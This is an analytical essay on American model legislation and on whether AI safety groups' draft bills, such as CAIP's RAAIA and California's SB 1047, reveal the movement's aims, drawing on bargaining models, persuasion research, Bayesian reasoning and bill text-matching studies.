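# Model legislation in American politics and what it reveals about a movement's aims

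## What a model bill is and how it can become law

A model bill is a draft statute that someone outside a legislature writes and offers to legislators, who may introduce all or part of it. Model bills are common in the United States because Congress and fifty state legislatures all make law, and state lawmakers often work part-time with hardly any staff, so a finished draft spares them the work of writing one. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom that traced copied bills with USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic, defines model bills as texts that lawmakers can copy and adapt for their own statehouses. Its reporters also called many of them wish lists for special interests.

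In the spring of 2011 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a membership body of state legislators and companies that adopts conservative model bills, was considering a proposal called the Phantom Damages Elimination Act. Kjose (2011), in *35 Day Mailing*, sent the text to the members of ALEC's civil justice task force, which she directed. It runs to about 200 words in four sections, and a legislator who liked the idea could file it almost unchanged. Suppose a hospital bills an injured patient $1,500 for a scan but accepts $500 from the patient and the insurer. Under the proposal, the person who caused the injury would owe $500 for the scan, while courts in many states would award the full $1,500.

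Model bills are easily confused with uniform acts and model acts. Lawyers reserve the term *uniform act* for a draft intended to become the same law in every state. The standard example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, secured loans and other business dealings. According to the Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the code jointly with the American Law Institute, all fifty states have enacted it in whole or in part. The commission also publishes "model acts" for subjects where a law can achieve most of its purpose even if some states adopt only parts of it. "Model bill" is a broader term that covers any draft written outside the legislature.

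A *discussion draft* is the text of a bill that members of a legislature publish for comment before they introduce it. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released one for a federal framework on artificial intelligence. They asked experts, companies and the public for comments to strengthen the bill before its formal introduction (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). CNA reported praise from a technology trade association and criticism from the consumer group Public Citizen. That same day, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a panel of House members, declined to support the text "as it currently stands" (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against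 its three-year freeze on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan could still introduce their text whenever they chose, whereas someone who writes a model bill has to find a legislator to introduce it.

A *messaging bill* is one that a legislator introduces to state a position, without expecting it to pass. Sponsors don't file bills under that label, so applying it is always a judgement about a bill's chances. A plausible example is the permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists it among bills that their sponsors had yet to introduce. The House then had one working week left before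 the midterm elections, and President Trump was calling talk of AI destroying the world a hoax. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, which may make the ban look a little less like a messaging bill in January.

### Who writes them

ALEC is the best-known producer of model bills. Conservative activists and state legislators founded it in Chicago in 1973. When the Center for Public Integrity looked into its finances, companies paid at least $12,000 to join and another $5,000 for a place on a task force, while legislators paid $100 for two years. Each task force covers one subject, and a legislator and a private-sector member chair it together. ALEC says its library holds more than 1,000 texts, and it approved 44 at a single annual meeting in Indianapolis. One of them, the Right to Compute Act, would let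 a state restrict the lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is narrowly tailored and demonstrably necessary to a compelling government interest.

States appoint the members of the Uniform Law Commission, who are unpaid lawyers, and provide most of its funding. It has drafted statutes since 1892, mostly on commerce, family matters and inheritance, and generally avoids politically controversial subjects, according to the Wisconsin Policy Project, a research series from the state's legislature. The American Law Institute, its partner on the commercial code, is a private society of lawyers, judges and scholars. It also wrote the Model Penal Code, which Duke Law Library's *researching uniform laws and model acts* (2008) lists among the best-known texts of this kind.

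Many other groups also write or promote model bills. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022) names think tanks such as the Goldwater Institute, religious groups such as the Congressional Prayer Caucus Foundation, and, on the left, the State Innovation Exchange and the American Legislative and Issue Campaign Exchange. Some groups work on a single issue. The American Federation for Children, for example, promotes model bills on school choice. Companies also write model bills, or have them written through an organization they belong to. The Center for Public Integrity found that Mark Behrens, a lawyer who was then private-sector chair of ALEC's civil justice task force, worked for a firm that represents companies in asbestos litigation. Some of the model bills his task force approved would reduce those companies'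 liability.

### From draft to statute

Model bills are often based on existing laws. The Phantom Damages proposal borrowed from a 2003 Texas provision and a recent Colorado bill. In 2005, Florida passed its "Stand Your Ground" law, which lets people meet a threat with force instead of retreating, and an ALEC task force turned it into a model bill some months later. A model bill can therefore copy something one state has already accepted, which makes it much less of a departure than a draft with no precedent.

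Next the group has to adopt the draft as its own, and ALEC's procedure for this is elaborate. Under the rules it revised in May 2009, which Kjose enclosed with her mailing, a proposal had to reach the staff 45 days before a task force met, and the staff sent it to members at least 35 days before. Members could amend it at the meeting. Approval took a majority of the legislators present and, in a separate count, a majority of the private-sector members. Education Week (2012) described the same double tally. The Center for Public Integrity's reporters wrote that corporate votes at ALEC equal those of lawmakers, which is true but understates the arrangement, because the separate counts gave each side a veto. The board of directors then had thirty days. If no director asked for a review, the draft became ALEC policy without a board vote. If one did, supporters and opponents shared twenty minutes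 to make their cases, and the board could affirm the text, reject it or send it back.

ALEC's current rules give elected officials more say, at least on paper. According to its *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026), only elected officials may introduce a proposal, and only the board, which consists entirely of elected officials, may approve one for the organisation. An adopted model expires after ten years unless the members renew it. ALEC publishes the finished texts, but outsiders have had trouble seeing how the members arrive at them. Brookings' *ALEC's influence over lawmaking in state legislatures* called the drafting process notoriously secretive, and in 2017 ALEC kept an Arizona Republic reporter out of its task force sessions in Denver.

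The Uniform Law Commission works more slowly and in public. Each draft gets at least two years of work, and the drafting committees post their versions online for comment. The full commission reviews the text section by section at two or more annual meetings. Each state then casts one vote, and approval requires a majority of the states present and at least twenty states in total.

A single advocacy organisation can write a model bill and post it the same week, without seeking wider agreement. A model bill may therefore have the support of twenty state delegations or of only one small office. Even a large membership does not guarantee broad agreement, since ALEC warns that its models may not reflect the position of any individual member.

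The outside authors decide every word of a model bill until a legislator agrees to sponsor it. Only a member can introduce the bill, and the member may change it first. The text then usually goes to the legislature's drafting office, whose lawyers fit it to the state's existing code. Michael Watson, a Mississippi state senator who often requested model language through those lawyers, told the Center for Public Integrity how the conversation went: "Let's pull in the good pieces and put some legislation together." Sometimes the sponsor chooses to keep the model nearly verbatim.

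After a bill is introduced, a committee hears witnesses and may amend it. The bill's outside authors can be among those witnesses. Legislators who introduced ALEC's asbestos models called Behrens to testify as an expert at least 13 times. Outside authors can't vote, though, and many bills fail at this stage or soon after. In Utah in 2026, a bill on AI safety plans and incident reports cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast.

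The Great American AI Act shows how much a bill can change after it is drafted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the June draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up by committee jurisdiction. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a proposal for audits and transparency reports. By mid-September, none of these bills had reached the House floor.

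As introduced on July 23, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By December 1 Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. If an elected co-author can lose control of his own bill this way, an interest group that only sent in a draft has very little control over what happens to it.

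A bill that survives committee needs a majority in each chamber (Nebraska has only one), in identical form, and then the signature of the governor or the president. Outside groups can still lobby at the end, but only for approval or rejection. In May 2026 a technology trade association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Most model bills don't get that far. The USA TODAY and Arizona Republic reporters found that about a fifth of the copies of ALEC models they traced became law.

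### What a group can want from a draft

The obvious purpose of a model bill is to have legislatures pass it as written. Uniform acts are the clearest case, since a commercial code that differs from state to state isn't uniform. *Comparison Uniform Law Interstate Compact* (2024), from APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, notes that the Uniform Law Commission urges legislatures to adopt such acts exactly as written. Legislatures can and do change the text.

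Groups write other drafts for legislators to borrow from selectively. They expect a legislator to take a definition or a reporting duty, for example, and they count partial borrowing as a success. Debbie Lesko, who carried 18 bills copied from ALEC models in the Arizona legislature, described the models as templates that a lawmaker can modify "instead of reinventing the wheel". A clause in such a draft is evidence that the group would like it enacted, but much weaker evidence that the group would insist on it.

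A draft can also be an opening bid, in which its authors ask for more than they expect or need to get. This is hard to detect because an opening bid and a sincere demand can have the same wording. A reader in November could suppose that Trahan had always regarded the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law as something to trade away. But her party had won the House on November 3, which left her with less need to bargain with Republicans. The July text fits both explanations equally well, so choosing between them takes other evidence.

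Finally, a group may publish a draft to state what it believes the problem requires, whether or not any legislature is ready to act. Statutory form suits this purpose because a bill has to name the official, the power and the penalty, while an essay can just call for "strong oversight". ALEC describes all its adopted models as representing the perspectives of the organisation and its members. Some of the texts it approves can do little more than express a view, such as a resolution to commemorate the country's 250th anniversary.

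One document can serve several of these purposes at once. A state could enact the Right to Compute Act in full. A legislator could copy its "narrowly tailored" test into another bill, or introduce the whole act in the hope of settling for a weaker one. Meanwhile, the text on ALEC's website serves as a declaration that computing is a fundamental right. Drafters also can't control how legislatures use their work. The Uniform Law Commission may offer a text for adoption in full, but a legislature may still adopt only the parts it wants.

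In 2024 and 2025, AI safety advocates, who seek to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, published model bills, including two from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. The drafts proposed permits, emergency powers and criminal penalties for frontier AI, and opponents read them as the movement's real programme. Was that inference fair or mistaken, or did opponents confuse a draft with a binding programme or a pending bill?

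## The inference from a draft to its authors' aims, in theory

In 2024 the libertarian magazine Reason published *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, in which Neil Chilson attacked two proposals to regulate frontier AI. Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, and used to be chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to his author page at Reason. The proposals were CAIP's first model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA), and California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced with the backing of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Chilson blamed both on a faction within effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar. He argued that extremists write manifestos but "rarely propose legislation exposing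 just how far they're willing to go", and that this faction had now done so.

To get from the draft to the movement's real programme, a reader has to accept four claims:

1. The draft contains some provision, such as a permit rule for frontier AI.
2. Its authors want that provision.
3. They hold it as a settled goal, meaning that they would enact it if they could, whatever they happen to be asking for now.
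4. The AI safety movement shares the goal.

Each step in the inference adds doubt. Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure that the permit rule is in the text. If it is, he thinks it 80 percent likely that the authors want it. If they want it, he thinks it 60 percent likely that it is a settled goal, and if it is, 50 percent likely that the movement shares it. The chance that all four claims hold is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 23 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone who knows the groups well might put every one of them higher. But a reader can find each claim at least as likely as not and still have good reason to doubt that all four are true.

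### What would confirm or break each claim

Anyone can check whether a provision is in a draft by reading it, including the definitions and exemptions, yet people still get this wrong or accuse each other of it. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe (2024), writing as CAIP's executive director, replied that Chilson had misdescribed RAAIA, including how long its emergency powers could last. It is harder to check a forecast of how officials would apply a draft. Chilson counted more than 30 variations of the word "reasonable" in Senate Bill 1047 and argued that a hostile regulator could use such vague language to block new models. Reading the bill isn't enough to test that forecast, but looking at how agencies and courts have handled similar wording would help.

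A statute has to contain things its drafters may not care about, so it can be hard to tell whether they want a particular provision. A bill that creates an offence needs a penalty, for example, so a drafter with no strong view on prison terms will still include one, perhaps copied from another law. The authors' other statements and actions are better evidence. Green-Lowe called it "crucial that Congress swiftly passes RAAIA", which is good evidence that CAIP wanted the bill as a whole but weaker evidence that it wanted any one clause. A memo that marked the permit rule as something to trade away would be strong evidence against the claim that CAIP wanted that rule. With Senate Bill 1047, it is also unclear whose wishes the text reflects, since Wiener was an author too.

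A settled goal should survive changes in circumstances. If a group keeps a provision through several drafts, against the advice of its allies, and presses for it again when its political prospects improve, the goal looks settled. If the group drops the provision because someone showed that it wouldn't work, it was a working proposal. Dropping it under political pressure is weak evidence either way, since people with settled goals also drop provisions when they lack the votes.

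Evidence about the movement as a whole has to come from what other organisations endorsed, drafted, paid for or opposed. Chilson pointed to shared funders and personal ties, which make agreement more likely, but a donor can fund groups that disagree with each other. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, gave stronger evidence on the Lawfare podcast after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. He said the bill had become "a litmus test" in which people who supported it counted as part of the AI safety community and people who didn't could expect to be less welcome. If he was right, the community supported that bill, but this doesn't show that it supported RAAIA, a different text with much broader powers. His evidence is also circular, because if support for a bill decides who counts as a member, the members will naturally agree about the bill. Chilson himself blamed only "a radical E.A.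 faction", so extending the charge to everyone in AI safety goes further than he did.

### When drafters write a bill to pass

The four claims treat a draft as evidence of what its authors want. The standard economic model of proposals gives a reason to think that this evidence will be distorted. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official proposes a budget, and nobody else can put an alternative on the ballot. If voters reject the proposal, a fall-back budget takes effect under a rule that the official doesn't control. Most voters might prefer a moderate budget, but they can only choose between the proposal and the fall-back, so the official (the "agenda setter") asks for the largest amount that a majority will accept.

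The same reasoning works for a bill. We can put AI regulation on a line, with current law at 0 and stricter laws at higher numbers. A legislator's ideal is 2, and she likes a law less the farther it is from 2 in either direction. According to *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), if she is fully informed, she accepts a proposal when it is at least as close to her ideal as the status quo is. Current law is 2 away from her ideal, so she accepts anything from 0 to 4.

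Two drafters with ideals of 6 and 9 would both offer 4, the best law either can get. If either offered his ideal, she would refuse and current law would stay at 0. Measured by squared distance, a common choice in these models, moving from current law to 4 cuts the loss from 36 to 4 for the drafter at 6 and from 81 to 25 for the drafter at 9. A reader who has only the text can't tell the two apart. A drafter with an ideal of 3 would offer 3. Romer and Rosenthal make the same point about budgets: a setter who could pass more than he wants can also pass exactly what he wants. A reader can therefore infer an ideal of exactly 3 from a draft at 3, but only an ideal of 4 or higher from a draft at 4, so a draft written to pass can understate its drafter's aims by any amount.

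Drafters may also change their offer without changing their aims. The main result in Romer and Rosenthal is that a worse fall-back lets the setter pass a larger proposal. They had Oregon in mind, where a school district could levy a certain amount without a vote. The amount depended on the district's tax base in 1916 and grew by 6 percent a year. Districts with a small base in 1916 had a tiny fall-back, often zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would end up spending more than otherwise similar ones, because voters who rejected a proposal would leave their district with little or no levy. They had not yet tested this. In the AI example, suppose an accident makes current law look worse to the legislator, as if it now stood at −1. It is then 3 away from her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 5, and both drafters raise their offer to 5. Someone who compared the old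 drafts with the new ones might conclude that the drafters had become more radical, when only the legislator's view of current law had changed.

The setter's power comes from the voters' inability to write their own proposal, but a legislator can amend a model bill. Given a draft at 4, she could cut it to 2 and pass that. Romer and Rosenthal say in a note that legislatures may offer much more room than referendums for trading votes, forming coalitions and producing new alternatives. But a part-time state lawmaker with little staff may have nobody to write an alternative, which gives the outside drafter back some of the setter's power. The model should therefore work better for state bills than for a draft aimed at Congress, as CAIP's was.

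It also assumes that the legislator can tell where a draft lies on the line. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) starts from the same bargain, in which both sides gain only from policies below twice the responder's ideal, but considers responders who may be unable to evaluate the proposals they receive. Many legislators seem to be in this position when they face a technical bill on AI. Such a legislator might let a 6 through because it looked like a 3, or refuse a 3 because it might be a 6, so a drafter can no longer work out the ceiling from the legislator's ideal.

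Drafters seldom know exactly what a legislator will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that a proposer who faces this uncertainty may do best to offer a menu and let the other side choose. If more legislators are close to the status quo than to the proposer, the menu should include everything from the status quo up to the proposer's ideal. A model bill meant for legislators to borrow from selectively looks rather like such a menu. Its strictest option shows what the drafter would most like, so Chilson's kind of reading would correctly identify the drafter's ideal, but not the least the drafter would accept.

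### When the draft is an opening bid

Suppose instead that the legislator compromises on a law midway between the draft and her ideal of 2, provided that it leaves her no worse off than current law. A drafter who wants 3 should now write 4, because halfway between 4 and 2 is 3. One who wants 4 should write 6. Drafters who want 6 or 9 should also write 6, because any higher draft would put the compromise above 4, and she would reject it.

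| Drafter's ideal | What he writes if the legislator must take it or leave it | What he writes if she meets him halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 |

A draft at 4 can thus come from someone who wants 9 and is being realistic, or from someone who wants 3 and is haggling. To infer the aim from the text, a reader needs to know whether the author expected to bargain over it. Even an opening bid doesn't necessarily exaggerate the author's aim, since the drafter who wants 9 understates his aim in both columns.

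*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) models bargaining over several rounds, in which the proposer may try again after each rejection. Suppose a drafter's ideal is 6 and he doesn't know whether the legislator's is 2 or 4. He could ask for 6 first, since a legislator at 4 would prefer that to current law, and come down to 4 if she refuses. But a legislator at 4 who expects this has reason to refuse the 6 and wait for the 4 she wants. The plan works only if she dislikes waiting enough to accept the 6. In this case the first draft is sincere, and the later offer shows what the drafter would settle for, though what he wants hasn't changed.

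An obvious objection to the halfway rule is that a calculating legislator who can amend the bill would write 2 into it whatever the draft asked for. An exaggerated demand works only if something makes her concede because the other side has conceded.

### Do extreme first requests work?

The best-known evidence that people respond this way comes from an experiment that Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975. According to SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, their assistants asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Some students heard only that request. Others were first asked to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years, and heard the zoo request after they refused. A third group first heard another small request, to test whether merely asking twice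 made a difference. Psychologists call the tactic of starting with a large request "door-in-the-face". Cialdini's explanation was that the drop to a smaller request feels like a concession, and people think they owe a concession in return.

For *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment at the University of Cologne with 410 people, 317 of them women. A reader posted extracts from the paper, including the results of both studies, on the annotation service Hypothesis (2021). In Arizona, 54.1 percent of people agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the large request, compared with 33.3 percent in each of the other groups. In Cologne, 51.3 percent agreed after refusing the large request, compared with 37.9 percent of those who heard only the zoo request and 29.6 percent of those who heard another small request first. If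 the tactic had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 51.3 and 37.9 percent would occur by chance about three times in a hundred.

The replication matters a good deal because the original study was tiny. If its three groups were the same size, the gap between 54.1 and 33.3 percent is a difference of five students. Genschow and colleagues also left out the people who said yes to the large request. Those people would probably have agreed to the zoo request too, so leaving them out should, if anything, make the effect look smaller.

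Other studies are less encouraging about the tactic. Medical Xpress' *Famous 'door-in-the-face' persuasion strategy results in verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (2012) describes work at the University at Buffalo in which the tactic made people more likely to agree to something but had no significant effect on whether they did it. UT News' *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) reports that the psychologist Marlone Henderson found that asking outright may work better, and that he warned an extreme request could put some people off good deeds altogether. *The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, adds that the tactic could become less effective once people detect it.

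With a bill, as in the zoo experiment, a group may ask for a lot, be refused, and then ask for less, but almost everything else is different. The students were alone with a stranger and answered on the spot, while a legislator has weeks to think, colleagues to consult and long experience of people who ask for too much. The students saw the smaller request as a concession because the same person made both requests a moment apart. If CAIP asked for permits and some other organisation later asked for incident reports, neither would have conceded anything. The large request in the experiment was also gone as soon as a student refused it, whereas a published draft stays online, where opponents can quote it for years, as Chilson's article shows.

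So the experiment gives drafters a motive to ask for too much, at least if they believe the tactic also works in politics. It can't show that the people who wrote a particular bill had that motive.

### What does it cost to publish a draft?

Some groups publish a draft mainly for the statement it makes. In *Congress* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew described "position taking" as one of the main ways members of Congress seek re-election. A member makes a public judgement on something that voters or other political actors care about, and can earn their approval whether or not anything comes of it. The position taker, Mayhew wrote, is "a speaker rather than a doer". One of his examples is Senator James K. Vardaman of Mississippi, who campaigned for years to repeal the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying people the vote because of their race. Repeal would have needed two-thirds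 of both chambers and three-quarters of the states, but Vardaman could win approval for proposing it without coming close to that support. He may well have believed in repeal too, since politicians can sincerely hold the positions they take to win approval.

Introducing a bill can be position taking. Highton and Rocca (2005), in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, count sponsorship among the ways members take positions without a recorded vote. They studied abortion in the 101st Congress and found that constituents' opinions helped determine which members spoke up and what they said, while party mattered less than it does in recorded votes. They argue that such positions are less connected to policy, so parties have less reason to police them.

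An advocacy group has donors, staff and supporters rather than constituents. Extending Mayhew's idea to such groups is a reasonable guess. A strict draft might please a group's donors more than a mild one would, even if the staff doubt that Congress will pass it. The text would then reflect the tastes of the people the group needs to please.

Economists would ask whether the statement is cheap talk. Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and doesn't commit him to anything, so people with different aims can send it. A costly signal is one that a person with other aims wouldn't find worth sending. Chilson's line about manifestos is in effect an argument about costly signals. Anyone can write a manifesto, but a bill takes legal work and may frighten off moderate allies.

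Suppose that any group loses 3 units of goodwill by publishing a strict draft. A group committed to the permit rule values getting it into public debate at 5, so it publishes. A group that doesn't much care about permits would gain only 1, so it doesn't. A haggler, which wants only incident reports but thinks a frightening draft will help it get them, might expect to gain 4, so it publishes too. The loss of goodwill therefore deters indifferent groups but not hagglers. To tell hagglers from committed groups, one would look for sacrifices that a haggler wouldn't make, such as turning down a willing sponsor because he wanted to delete the permit rule.

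The group must also have expected the loss. Mayhew reports that House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater lost far more ground in the 1964 election than colleagues who didn't sign. The signers seem to have thought that backing Goldwater would help them, so the result doesn't show how much they were willing to lose. Likewise, the hostile reception of RAAIA is evidence of CAIP's commitment only if CAIP expected it.

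Evidence in Chilson's own article weakens his contrast between manifestos and bills, and with it the idea that bills expose aims that manifestos conceal. He reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he calls one of the most influential effective altruist organisations, had openly said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. He also cites its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for his willingness to see rogue data centres bombed. RAAIA would have let companies go on building frontier AI if they got a permit. The most extreme aims in the article were therefore already public. The people who stated them didn't write RAAIA, so this evidence doesn't establish anything about CAIP's aims.

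### How far a draft should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to put these considerations together. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.2 that a group holds a permit rule as a settled goal. She thinks that such a group would publish a draft with a permit rule with probability 0.6, and that a group without the goal would do so with probability 0.3, perhaps as an opening bid or to please its donors. Then the draft appears. The new probability that the group has the goal is

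(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3.

The draft is evidence that the group has the goal, since it raises her estimate from one in five to one in three. She should still think the group probably doesn't have it.

How much the draft changes her estimate depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 2 to 1. If she decides almost nobody would publish such a draft without meaning it, and lowers the 0.3 to 0.06, the probability rises to about 0.71. This is roughly what Chilson needs to be true. If she thinks both kinds of group are equally likely to publish, she learns nothing and stays at 0.2. The draft can also be evidence against the goal. A group that badly wants a permit rule might hide that aim to win a smaller change first, as the drafters with ideals of 6 and 9 did when they offered 4. If such groups publish strict drafts only 20 percent of the time, compared with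 30 percent for the others, the probability falls to one in seven.

Her conclusion also depends on her starting point. A reader who began at 0.5 and used the original likelihoods would end at two-thirds. That may be why two reasonable people can read the same bill, treat it as equally good evidence, and still disagree about what its authors want.

Further independent evidence can quickly change her estimate. Suppose the group refuses to trade the permit rule for a bill that has a real chance of passing, and she judges this refusal three times as likely from a group with the settled goal as from one without it. Her probability that the group has that goal rises from one-third to 0.6. A press release that repeats the contents of the draft would barely change that probability, because any group will praise a bill it publishes.

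If a strict draft makes it more likely that a group has a certain goal, the absence of one must make it less likely. With the original figures, the probability should drop from 0.2 to 0.125 when a group publishes something milder, or nothing. Someone who takes harsh drafts as revealing the goal and mild ones as hiding it is no longer using drafts as evidence. Chilson comes close to doing this. He takes RAAIA's severity as revealing what its backers want, and he calls the milder language of Senate Bill 1047 deceptive. He can defend himself by arguing that the California bill would be severe in practice, which is a claim about what the text would do.

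### A weak inference or a category error?

All of this assumes that the reader is asking a sensible question but may lack the evidence to answer it. A category error is a different kind of mistake. The term goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which argued that Descartes and his followers had treated the mind as the same general kind of thing as the body, only non-physical. In his best-known illustration, retold in The Philosophers' Magazine, a visitor tours a university's libraries, laboratories and other buildings and then asks where the university is. He has seen all the buildings but thinks the university is one more item of the same kind, when it is the way all those parts are organised.

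One way to tell the two mistakes apart is to ask whether more evidence would help. Concluding from a single draft that CAIP will never give up permits is a weak inference, but later drafts or internal emails could strengthen or refute it. Touring more buildings wouldn't fix the visitor's mistake, because he has the wrong idea of what a university is.

No member of Congress had introduced RAAIA, so asking which committee had scheduled it for a vote would be a category error. Chilson listed it under "proposed bills" with Senate Bill 1047, which had already passed the California Senate, but he avoided this error and told his readers that RAAIA had no congressional sponsor. CAIP had announced the text as "sweeping model legislation" in a release that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *RTFB*.

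The phrase "the movement's programme" is easier to misread, because it can mean two things. It may mean what most people in AI safety want, and a survey could support or refute a claim about that. Or it may mean a programme that the movement has adopted, as ALEC's board adopts a model bill. A reader who looks for an adopted programme makes the same mistake as Ryle's visitor, because the AI safety movement isn't another organisation alongside CAIP and the Center for AI Safety, and it has no board that could adopt anything.

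## Studies that trace copied text through state legislatures

A legislator who copies a model bill usually keeps much of its wording, so anyone with both texts can look for overlap. Political scientists and reporters have done this across hundreds of thousands of state bills. Their counts are good evidence of how often legislators take up outside drafts and how often the copies become law, but much weaker evidence of what the drafters wanted.

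### How text matching works

Suppose a model bill contains the first of these clauses and a legislator introduces a bill that contains the second. Both are invented.

- A developer shall report serious incidents to the agency within ten days.
- A developer shall report serious safety incidents to the agency within thirty days.

The simplest method is to search the bill for an exact string of words from the model. Anyone can check a match by eye, but small edits defeat the search. Here the legislator has added "safety" and changed "ten" to "thirty", so the longest string the clauses still share is five words, and a search for six-word strings would miss the copy.

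Cosine similarity ignores the order of the words and compares how often each one occurs. The researcher turns each text into a list of word counts, A and B, and calculates

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

The score is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Neither clause in the example repeats a word. The clauses have 12 and 13 words and share 11, so the score is 11 / (√12 × √13), or about 0.88.

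Cosine similarity ignores word order, so "The agency shall notify the developer" and "The developer shall notify the agency" get a perfect 1, though they put the duty on opposite parties. It also compares whole documents. If the bill had another 900 words, all different from one another and none of them in the model, the score would drop from 0.88 to about 0.11, even though the copied clause remained.

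Local alignment avoids this problem by finding the best-matching pair of passages within two longer texts. The usual method, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, comes from molecular biology, where it is used to match genetic sequences. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* describes a search tool for journalists that adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. In the example, eleven matching words add 22 points, and subtracting one point for the "safety" gap and another for the change from ten days to thirty leaves 20. An exact copy of the model's clause would score 24. The 900 extra words don't affect the score. Meaning doesn't affect it either, so a legislator who inserted "not" after "shall" would reverse the clause but lower the score by only one point.

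Matthew Burgess and colleagues presented the detector in *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), a computing conference paper. It drew on more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model bills. Aligning every text with every other could have taken thousands of years, so the tool first picks the 100 documents most similar to a given text and aligns only those. Its makers got a decent set of matches only at scores above 100. Each matching word earns two points, so reaching such a score takes more than 50 matching words. Even a verbatim copy of the reporting clause would fall far short, and the core of a permit rule could be just as short as that clause.

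Legislative boilerplate can produce matches between unrelated bills. Bills in different states, for example, open with nearly the same enacting formula. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) used local alignment to find matching passages in about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, and lowered the scores of passages that resembled many others. They compared each matched passage with a random sample of 1,000 matches and multiplied its score by one minus the average cosine similarity. A passage with a score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.3 would end up with 70.

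They then tested the method against tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills on the same subject. Only 6 percent of the pairs they examined belonged to the same table. Pairs with high alignment scores usually came from the same table, but most pairs from the same table didn't have high scores. A strong match is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar things, but bills without one may still be similar. On a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, alignment scored 0.17, slightly better than cosine similarity at 0.15, while random guessing scored 0.06.

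### How often copies become law

In 2013, Molly Jackman made an early count for Brookings of state bills that used wording from ALEC models. She took 169 models that a watchdog site, ALEC Exposed, had tagged as the most significant, and searched a legal database for strings of their text in state bills from 2011 and 2012. She found 132 matching bills in 34 states, more than 90 percent of them sponsored by Republicans. Jackman reported that 12 of the bills, or 9 percent, became law, but her table of enacted bills lists only 11, which would be 8 percent. She compared this rate with that of Congress, which passed fewer than 2 percent of its bills in the same period, and concluded that ALEC's models had a better chance of passing than most legislation.

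State legislatures pass a far larger share of the bills their members introduce than Congress does, so Congress is the wrong baseline for state bills. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2012* (2012) counts 1,191 bills that were alive in that year's session, of which 295, or 24.8 percent, became law. In Michigan, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Legislative Action on Bills and Joint Resolutions*, members introduced 2,095 House bills in 2011 and 2012, and the Senate passed 498 House bills, equal to about 24 percent of the number introduced. Both figures come from the period Jackman examined.

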